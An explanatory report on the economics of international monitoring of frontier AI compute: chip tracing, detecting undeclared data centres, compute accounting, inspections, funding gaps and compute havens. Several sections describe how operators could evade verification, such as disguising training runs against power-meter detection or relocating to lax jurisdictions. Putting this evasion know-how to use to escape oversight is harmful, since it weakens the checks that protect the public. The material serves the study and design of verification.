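# Free-riding and under-provision in international monitoring of frontier AI compute

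## What a shared regime for monitoring AI compute would be

Frontier AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres able to train or run the most capable AI systems. States could agree to monitor it together by declaring the hardware, observing how its owners use it, and checking one another's declarations through a common body. A monitoring regime is an agreement of this kind, together with the bodies that do the checking. No such regime exists as of December 2026.

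If monitoring stops a dangerous AI project, every country is safer, including those that contributed nothing. But the burdens, such as inspectors' salaries, reporting duties and outsiders' access to data centres, fall on whoever does the monitoring. Some states and developers might therefore contribute too little, or do the job badly, and rely on the rest. How serious this risk is depends a good deal on what the parties would have to do.

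### Why compute

A developer trains an AI system by running a very long calculation on a large amount of data, usually for months and on many thousands of chips. Governments would rather base their rules on what the finished system can do, but often nobody knows that until training ends, and by then a thief may already have copied it. The developer does know the size of the calculation beforehand, so agreements can use a compute threshold, the amount of computation or chips above which their rules apply. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, took 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, FLOP for short) as the emerging standard. He put GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that.

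Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, bases his case on physical facts. He and his colleagues estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips are under 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules about them would leave nearly all computing unaffected. At many steps of the supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, each sensitive good on the list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states control nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The buildings that house the largest training runs would also be hard to hide. Belfield projected that by 2030 the largest run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, on tens of millions of chips drawing 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people.

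Belfield acknowledges that his case depends mainly on more compute continuing to produce more capable systems. If better algorithms let developers do the same with far fewer chips, or if developers learned to spread one run across many small sites, monitoring compute would catch less. A second premise, about where chips are made, is less secure than it was in 2024, when Belfield wrote that the companies that mattered were in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips available to it while it tried to build its own, though he thought the Chinese effort was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).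 A regime that included China would need Chinese chipmakers' records as well as Nvidia's.

Critics of the nuclear comparison have objected that AI is intangible software. Belfield answers that the trained model may be intangible, but the process of making it certainly isn't. This is right, but it also implies a limit to monitoring compute. Monitors can find a giant training run, but they are much less likely to find a finished model that somebody has copied onto a modest number of chips elsewhere.

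### One regime, step by step

In 2023 academics, companies and the UN Secretary-General called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear facilities. These calls gave little detail. Belfield gives more in his proposal for an International AI Agency, which would set safety standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, help spread the technology's benefits. He also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement alongside it, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to govern who may buy the best chips.

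Under a shared regime, chipmakers would first give every advanced chip a unique identifier. Makers, sellers and resellers would then report each transfer to a registry that tracked the chip from fabrication to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Owners of large data centres would notify their own governments, which would share limited, aggregated information with one another.

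A company would then tell its government before any run above the threshold. In time, it might also have to submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. Only a few companies can carry out such runs, and Belfield estimates that they can do so only once or twice a year, so he expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs.

The agency's secretariat compares the records. Suppose the registry lists 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at one site. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that, so the site would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If the site's usage reports show three months of nearly constant work and nobody has declared a training run, the secretariat has reason to ask what the chips were doing. The explanation may be innocent, since serving an existing model to customers also keeps chips busy. Remote technical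 checks could reduce the uncertainty without exposing the content of the computation.

Inspectors would visit when the records don't settle the matter. Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters and have inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, so that they see as little of a company's trade secrets as possible. He doesn't expect such inspections soon. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its members didn't agree on the model text for its inspections until the early 1970s.

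If a training run broke the rules, the domestic regulator would halt it and might penalise the developer and the data centre. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would stop exporting large quantities of the newest chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, and would resume once it was. Belfield argues that this would hurt the state because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so no state could rely on a stockpile for long.

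Two choices in this design affect who pays. One is how much checking the agency does itself. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave each government to supervise its own companies, whereas Belfield's agency would inspect firms and sites directly. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree. The more checking national governments do, the more the regime relies on work that no common budget covers. The other choice is membership. Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely than one that included it, because of the general antagonism between the US and China, Chinese objections to US chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would not monitor China, even though the rivalry with China is what makes monitoring seem urgent.

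### Free-riding, and three ways to fall short

Ten households on one street are considering hiring a night watchman at $20 an hour. His patrol would protect every household, including any that didn't pay, and protecting one would not reduce the protection of the others. The patrol is therefore a *public good*, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting from it and one party's use leaves no less for anyone else.

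Suppose a night watchman costs $20 an hour, and the first hour of patrol each night is worth $5 to each of ten households, the second $4, the third $3, the fourth $2 and the fifth $1. Together, the households value those hours at $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10. The street does best with four hours, because the fourth is worth exactly what it costs and the fifth is worth less. But no single household gains more than $5 from an hour, so if each decides alone, none hires a watchman. Economists use *under-provision* to mean any supply below the level at which one more unit costs as much as all parties together gain from it, which here is four hours. If some households hire the watchman together, a household that benefits from the patrol without paying is *free-riding*.

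An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. For example, a household that never locks its garden gate saves itself some bother but gives burglars a way into the neighbours' gardens on either side.

A state can fail a compute-monitoring regime in three ways, which call for different remedies. It can underfund the common body, by paying late or by voting for a budget too small for the inspections it has agreed to. It can sign and pay its dues but neglect monitoring at home, by tolerating gaps in its chip registry or never auditing its data centres. A developer that files careless reports weakens domestic monitoring too. Or the state can stay outside the agreement, benefit from whatever safety the members produce, and perhaps try to attract AI companies that dislike the rules. Belfield calls a country that does this a "compute haven", by analogy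 with a tax haven.

A state can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. A government with a strict regulator might owe the agency three years of dues, and one that pays on time might have a regulator that never inspects anyone. Belfield mostly uses "free-riding" to mean states undercutting the safety rules of others, either by neglecting regulation at home or by staying outside the regime. His remedy is for members to withhold chips from outsiders, since they can't withhold general safety. This gives states that want chips a reason to join and keep the safeguards. It does little about a member that keeps the safeguards but pays the agency too little, unless the parties make payment a condition of compliance.

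### What exists in December 2026

Governments and companies have not yet agreed on a regime for monitoring AI compute. The United States and China have agreed only to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They did so during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

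Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither the September list nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen includes a duty to declare chips or admit inspectors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

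The American companies have a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and establishes no common auditor, so each company works with its own. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment points out that the signatories merely "believe" each company "should" adopt the layers. They firmly promise only to meet regularly about standards. None of the four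 layers involves declaring compute to another state.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers showing adequate safeguards before they build beyond each limit, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so the limits would apply to capability rather than hardware. They did not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for safety and security work, which it said hurt its competitive position,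 without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. OpenAI has reason to present its caution as a sacrifice, but its account shows how free-riding looks to a developer that bears the burden of precautions that also benefit others.

Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the group next year. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, which include checks by independent experts on how developers manage risk, but no monitoring of compute. Burnham hopes for signatures in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The newest initiative, the Dumfries House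 Principles that King Charles III launched with AI companies on 4 December, isn't meant to shape a regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, is the agreement that deals most directly with hardware. VOA reports that the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They want to secure their supply chains rather than check what anyone trains.

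AP puts the budget of the US government's AI standards centre at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. The US is home to most of the leading developers, yet it spends much less on its centre than Britain does on its institute. The comparison is only suggestive, because both bodies test models and neither monitors compute. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries.

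## The tasks of compute monitoring and what they cost

A government that agreed to help monitor AI compute would take on several different jobs, which might include counting chips, searching for undeclared sites, checking what declared sites computed, sending inspectors, protecting people who reported violations, or paying engineers to develop tools that mostly don't exist yet. Some of this work could start within months, with clerks and cameras, but some needs years of engineering.

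None of the main technical studies estimates what a whole regime would cost. In an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss lost privacy and the exposure of military sites as drawbacks of monitoring, but not its financial cost. They think the danger from AI would outweigh these drawbacks in most cases. The existing dollar figures cover small parts of the work, and most are for research.

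### Counting and tracing chips

Tracing chips starts at the factories, and there are few to watch. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A chip register like the one Belfield proposes would then show who owns each chip and where it should be.

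Someone then has to check the register against the actual chips. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to detect removals. Scher and Thiergart think states could do this immediately if they granted access. Chips can also be located remotely by timing their replies to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Longview Philanthropy asked for accuracy of about 100 to 500 kilometres in its 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which also mentions an early prototype. The method is only as trustworthy as the chip's protection against tampering, which may not yet withstand a hostile state.

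Outsiders can already identify the owners of most frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, but a government that can demand sales records should be able to trace more chips than a non-profit can.

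National authorities in the chipmaking countries are the natural choice for this work because they already regulate the manufacturers. A common agency could merge their records, but one careless authority would leave a gap in the shared register. Economists call this a weakest-link good, meaning that the smallest contribution determines its level. The technical studies include no cost estimate. An estimate would have to cover registry staff and software, reporting by makers and resellers, spot counts, cameras, and any location feature added to the chips.

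### Finding undeclared sites

Even a perfect count of declared chips would miss hidden ones, so analysts search for those by combining satellite and infrared images, electricity data, building permits, company documents and human sources. This produces a list of suspected sites, which someone must then visit or otherwise identify.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, searches for hidden sites will fail before chip tracking or monitoring of known sites does.

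Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so a model requiring 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a capability that today requires a site just large enough for satellites to find would next year require only about 3 megawatts, at a site too small for them to find. An agency with a constant budget would therefore miss more of these sites each year, unless its methods improved as fast as the algorithms.

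Good chip tracking would make searches cheaper. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the parties would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

Intelligence services are the obvious choice for this search. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a state may be able to do this work without its rival's cooperation. It also has reason to do so with or without a treaty, because it wants to know what the rival is building. Free-riding therefore probably threatens this task least. But what an intelligence service learns is hard for third parties to verify, and the service may prefer not to share it. States that rely on a larger power's intelligence would get only what that power chose to tell them.

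Intelligence budgets for finding data centres are secret. The public figure is only $2.74 million, which Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists as a March 2026 grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving for a public tracker of data centres. Epoch works from open sources and looks for large, visible facilities. The facilities it had identified by the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's paper housed 15% of frontier AI chips. A full search would add the cost of satellite time, analysts and agents abroad, so the grant is a lower bound on the total.

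### Checking what declared clusters compute

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and rates these records "currently deployable". Software using such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to deceive the software, and nobody has systematically measured how it performs when they are. Power meters are also available now, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms.

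Monitoring by cloud providers may be enough for domestic rules. Robert Trager's *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* compares these providers to banks, which check their customers on the state's behalf. The extra cost would be mostly for reporting and audits, since the providers already collect the data. But a company that runs its own data centre has no outside provider to report on it, and a rival government will not trust reports from either kind of company.

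Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which the operator logs every job and a verifier re-runs a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which the verifier confirms 7 million. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the unconfirmed 200,000 chip-hours could have supplied about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of a threshold of 10^26. The same monthly gap at a hundred sites would total more than three times the threshold over a year, so the verifier must either keep each site's gap very small or rule out the possibility that the sites are working together.

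*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to collect the evidence. A device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world computes a *hash* of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes and their timestamps, while the operator stores the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a larger cluster doesn't need more checks, but its operator must pay to store more data.

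The design also helps rivals because each side can observe what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. It does not include re-running the computations, physically securing the building or searching for undeclared sites. It is meant to make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out unnoticed, and would not directly prevent the computation itself.

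Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Five engineers for four months, at an assumed $20,000 each per month, would cost $400,000. Equipping and operating real sites would cost more, but the studies don't estimate how much. That cost would include the devices, data storage, secure premises, and enough chips and electricity to re-run the samples.

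Meters inside the chips could leave less room for error, but they would take longer to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had them. The delay comes from making the meter secure and then replacing the world's stock of chips. The silicon itself would add little to the cost, since one proposed design would take up less than 1% of an H100. Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents. Generating them has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the computation itself, though researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* reported that the gap was closing.

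Ansari generally finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues reach a similar view after interviewing 18 experts. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people, and expect the hardware layers to remain open to circumvention until research advances. A newer working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), focuses on equipment that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres.

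Some checks would also reduce operators' revenue. Scher and Thiergart consider slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still run a model to answer users' questions but the groups couldn't efficiently train one together. They think this is feasible in under two years with cheap equipment. But at their illustrative speed, loading one large model would take about 75 days, so operators would occasionally need supervised periods at full speed. Some sites might have to stop generating images and video. For a cloud company, the lost revenue could matter far more than the price of the equipment.

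### Inspecting sites

Inspectors can substitute for much of this unfinished technology if states let them in. They can count chips, look for tampering, maintain cameras and, with permission, read the code that is running. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in August 2026 that governments wanting a reliable agreement now would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

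A national authority could inspect its own companies, but a rival country would want its own inspectors or a common agency's staff to take part. Reading code is the difficult part, because inspectors would learn valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with restricted contact with their home country.

The cost depends mainly on how many sites need visits. Scher and Thiergart say that, if things go well, inspectors might only have to cover the world's 50 largest data centres, but they think a much wider net is more likely. They cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, most of which did not do AI work. No study gives a budget. As an illustration, if each site needed ten inspectors at $250,000 a year each, staff would cost $125 million a year for 50 sites and $1.25 billion for 500. A lower compute threshold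 would therefore be expensive, because it would bring in more sites. Even $125 million is about one and a half times what Britain spends each year on its AI Security Institute. Travel, equipment, security and the data centres' lost time would add to these totals.

### Protecting whistleblowers

A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues propose programmes that let staff report specific violations confidentially, and interviews in which inspectors compare employees' accounts. These methods need little technology and have precedents. Scher and Thiergart expect them to work well, but Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, because the result depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues are probably right to be cautious about a small military project in a country that punishes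 dissent.

American law already offers whistleblowers some protection. According to IFP, California's SB-53 can cover employees who reasonably believe that AI development at their company creates a catastrophic danger, and a federal bill introduced in May 2025 would go further. But the government best placed to protect a whistleblower may be the one they are accusing, so a common agency or other countries might have to provide the reporting channel and a safe place to live. There is no cost estimate for this either, but the main costs would be secure communications, investigators, legal help, relocation and perhaps rewards, none of which requires new hardware.

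### Developing the tools, and who pays now

IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. They need expensive equipment. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building and testing prototypes tens of millions.

Philanthropists have provided much of the visible money. In 2024, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson planned to give $4.1 million for tamper-resistant devices that could check how AI chips are used, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Tallinn's share was $2.7 million, and the largest planned grant was $1.2 million to Amodo Design. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through its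 2025 call. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* sought about $8,000 a month for one researcher working on proofs of how much computation a training run had used. Even if Longview spent its maximum, its round and the 2024 one would total about $14 million, less than the cost of the cluster that IFP has in mind.

There are good economic reasons to expect this neglect. Once somebody publishes a working design, every country can use it, including those that paid nothing. Inventors in many fields accept that problem because they expect customers, but here the main customer would be a treaty body that doesn't exist. IFP thinks the work is too far from commercial use for industry to do alone. Governments, meanwhile, may hesitate to negotiate a treaty they can't verify, so the lack of tools and the lack of a treaty can prolong each other. If engineers began work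 on chip meters only when states signed an agreement in 2027, Ansari's figures imply that the meters would not be widespread before 2032.

Some of the research is more likely to be underfunded than the rest. AI companies want secure hardware to protect their models from theft, and the US government could use location checks to enforce its export controls, so both have their own reasons to pay for that work. The research most likely to be underfunded is the work needed only for a treaty, such as developing data centres that two rivals both trust.

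Funders may also be spending little because they consider a treaty unlikely, which would be a judgement about the odds rather than free-riding. The sums are small enough for one government or large AI company to cover, and a single funder would be enough if one good design served everyone (a best-shot good, in economists' terms). But a rival would want to test any design for hidden weaknesses before installing it, and that takes experts on both sides. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reported that mainland China had essentially no community working on treaty verification.

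In July 2026 employees of the AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. The signatories, who included chief executives and chief scientists, acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. They wanted a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026).

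OpenAI helped shape the wording. In its statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for pacing in September, and that Altman, Elon Musk and other heads of American AI firms soon agreed.

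IFP argues that government leadership may be necessary to get competing laboratories to work closely together, and that officials know better what a treaty would have to verify. Both are reasons for government to take part even if rich companies could easily afford the tools themselves. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy that would share test hardware, run prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data center. The companies would contribute equipment, philanthropists would fund prizes, and the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would run their own research programmes.

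| Task | Likely suppliers | Readiness | Cost figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracing chips | Chipmakers, national authorities, common agency | Registers and physical counts possible now; secure remote location checks need work | No estimate |
| Finding undeclared sites | Intelligence services, open-source researchers | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | $2.74 million grant for a public tracker (Epoch AI); intelligence budgets secret |
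| Checking declared clusters | Cloud providers at home; common agency or rival state abroad | Billing records available now; secure chip meters roughly 5 to 8 years from wide use (Ansari) | A few months' work by a small team for one demonstration device (Cankaya and colleagues); no estimate for a full system |
| Inspecting sites | National authorities, common agency, rival's inspectors | Possible now, given access | No estimate; $125 million a year for 50 sites under the assumptions above |
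| Protecting whistleblowers | National authorities, common agency, other states | Possible now; effectiveness uncertain | No estimate |
| Developing the tools | Philanthropists, governments, AI companies, universities | About 50 people at work (IFP) | $4.1 million round in 2024 (Survival and Flourishing Fund); $2–10 million call in 2025 (Longview Philanthropy); tens of millions for an ideal test cluster (IFP) |

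## How neglect by one state or developer endangers others

A government that neglects its monitoring duties saves money by employing fewer inspectors and not auditing its companies' usage reports. It may also become what Belfield calls a compute haven, and may attract projects that a stricter regulator would have stopped. If a project goes badly wrong, for example because thieves copy a dangerous model or the developer loses control of it, the damage can spread to countries that had no say in the project.

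Suppose proper checks would cost a government $50 million a year and reduce the expected harm to the world by $1 billion a year. If 2% of that harm would have fallen on its own people, the government would be paying $50 million to gain $20 million. It therefore has a reason to skip the checks, although doing so leaves the world $950 million worse off. A state that expected to suffer 10% of the harm would gain $100 million, so it would pay willingly. This is why the size of each contributor matters so much in economists' models of contributions.

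Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expect that some governments may deliberately use light rules to attract AI business, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. They think this is most likely where officials doubt that AI is dangerous. Such officials may be acting in good faith, because they see little risk to anyone. Strict oversight might also drive away foreign customers who fear that the supervising state will use its access to spy on them. It is unclear how strong the effect would be, and Heim and colleagues call for research on how readily AI companies would move to avoid oversight.

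### Bostrom's "risk externality"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), made a more extreme version of this argument. He imagined an advance in biotechnology that would let one malicious person start a pandemic and kill billions. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. States would therefore have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack.

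If a single state refused monitoring, people everywhere would remain exposed. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would impose a far larger "risk externality" on the rest of the world. He thinks other states would have grounds for complaint even if the state were otherwise well governed and refused because its constitution protects privacy.

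He describes what the necessary surveillance might look like. Everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would review whatever it flagged. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output.

Bostrom does not say that states should build such a system. He leaves open whether any technology this dangerous will appear, and he treats the danger as one reason for more surveillance, to be weighed against concerns such as the risk of totalitarian rule. Critics have sometimes missed this. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* attacked his plan as if he had presented it as a cure-all. Its writer later conceded in the comments that Bostrom claims less than that, but still rejected the narrower claim.

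Bostrom's argument about neighbours applies quite well to AI compute, since a country can regulate its own data centres perfectly and still suffer from a model trained elsewhere. His argument about watching citizens mostly doesn't apply, because the things to be watched are a few thousand large data centres, nearly all owned by companies or governments. Bostrom's tags would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. Ten inspectors at each of 3,000 data centres, at $250,000 per inspector, would cost $7.5 billion, less than 1% of that. Compute monitoring is closer to one of the milder measures Bostrom suggests for biology, in which a small number of closely monitored firms make DNA to order and nobody else can buy the machines.

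Some monitoring equipment does not need to observe people. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that uses only a meter on a site's electricity supply. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of work together, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm, which the software tracks as it drifts. In simulations where the operator claimed to be serving finished models to customers and made no effort to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These simulation results partly fill the gap that Ansari found in the evidence on power meters.

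Bostrom's scenario also requires almost perfect reliability because an attacker might need only hours or days, whereas monitors usually have months to notice a large training run. Kimpson and colleagues tested their detection software against eight ways of disguising training. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle defeated it, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model with this disguise, so a one-month run might take about two to nearly four months.

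This offers only limited comfort, for two reasons. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, so a single training run that monitors miss could affect every country, as one missed attacker would in Bostrom's example. And if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take a single chip in eight or nine years. Monitoring data centres would no longer control that capability, and governments that still wanted to control it would face a choice much closer to the one Bostrom describes. He warned that such narrow measures might protect people only for a time.

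How much one state's neglect matters also depends on the type of harm. Bostrom contrasts the pandemic with a severe form of global warming, in which dangerous emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. A regime could tolerate a few careless members if AI mostly causes many limited accidents, but not if one system could cause a catastrophe.

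### When developers can choose their regulator

Suppose ten jurisdictions monitor AI compute. Nine each have a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training run, and the tenth has a 20% chance. If one developer in each jurisdiction tried such a run and could not relocate, the authorities would catch 83% of them on average. But if a developer can relocate freely, it will go to the tenth jurisdiction and face only a 20% chance of detection.

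The nine careful governments can do little about this by working harder at home. If they all raised their detection rate from 90% to 99%, at great expense, the developer would still face only a 20% chance of detection in the tenth country. That chance would rise to 50% if the tenth government raised its own rate to 50%. An extra inspector is therefore most useful in the laxest jurisdiction, although its government may be the least interested in paying for one.

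Relocation costs money, however. Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion if the authorities caught it. Moving from a 90% to a 20% chance of detection would cut its expected loss by $700 million, so moving is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. It could easily cost more. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 100 megawatts of power, along with land, cooling, a grid connection and staff. Even governments that want such sites find them slow to build. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) urge European governments to speed up permits and grid connections and to approve some sites in advance. A developer that lost a year waiting for electricity might fall behind its competitors, which could hurt it more than complying with the rules.

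If ten developers started in the strict jurisdictions and only three could afford to move, the average chance of detection would be 69% rather than 20%, since seven would still face 90%. That average may be misleading, because the three that moved might be the ones that most needed monitoring. Developers with the most to hide gain the most from moving, and Heim and colleagues expect that a country acting alone would push malicious actors and high-risk projects towards places with less scrutiny.

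Renting chips abroad is a much cheaper way to move. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre without leaving China. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in other Southeast Asian data centres. These cases show that a developer can shift its training to another country without moving its staff or any chips. They don't show that developers would move to escape safety monitoring, because these companies wanted chips that US export controls made hard to get at home.

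A developer that rents chips is constrained mainly by whether the lax jurisdiction already has enough to spare. A country with careless inspectors poses a serious danger if it has a million chips for rent, but only a minor one if it has yet to build large data centres.

### Cloud providers and developers

Companies face the same temptation as states, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A cloud provider that skips customer checks saves staff time, signs contracts faster and keeps customers who do not want to answer questions. A developer that keeps poor logs saves engineering work and leaves inspectors less to examine. Either may also gain an advantage over more careful competitors.

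Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed compulsory bank-style customer checks. Cloud providers would have to gather information about customers who used more than a threshold amount of compute, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. But by June 2026 cloud providers in the United States still had no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The largest providers probably know a good deal about their biggest customers, but CNAS does not consider this informal knowledge a substitute for required checks and reports.

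The United States has its own reasons to keep rules on remote access to chips light. The Carnegie Endowment notes that light rules preserve American cloud companies' market share, let the government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, and give it leverage over them later. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would let the government treat remote access to chips as an export, and providers might then have to check that their customers were allowed to use them. The debate in Congress is about China rather than safety monitoring, but it suggests that the state with the most to gain from weak customer checks could be a large power with a big cloud industry, not only a small country trying to attract one.

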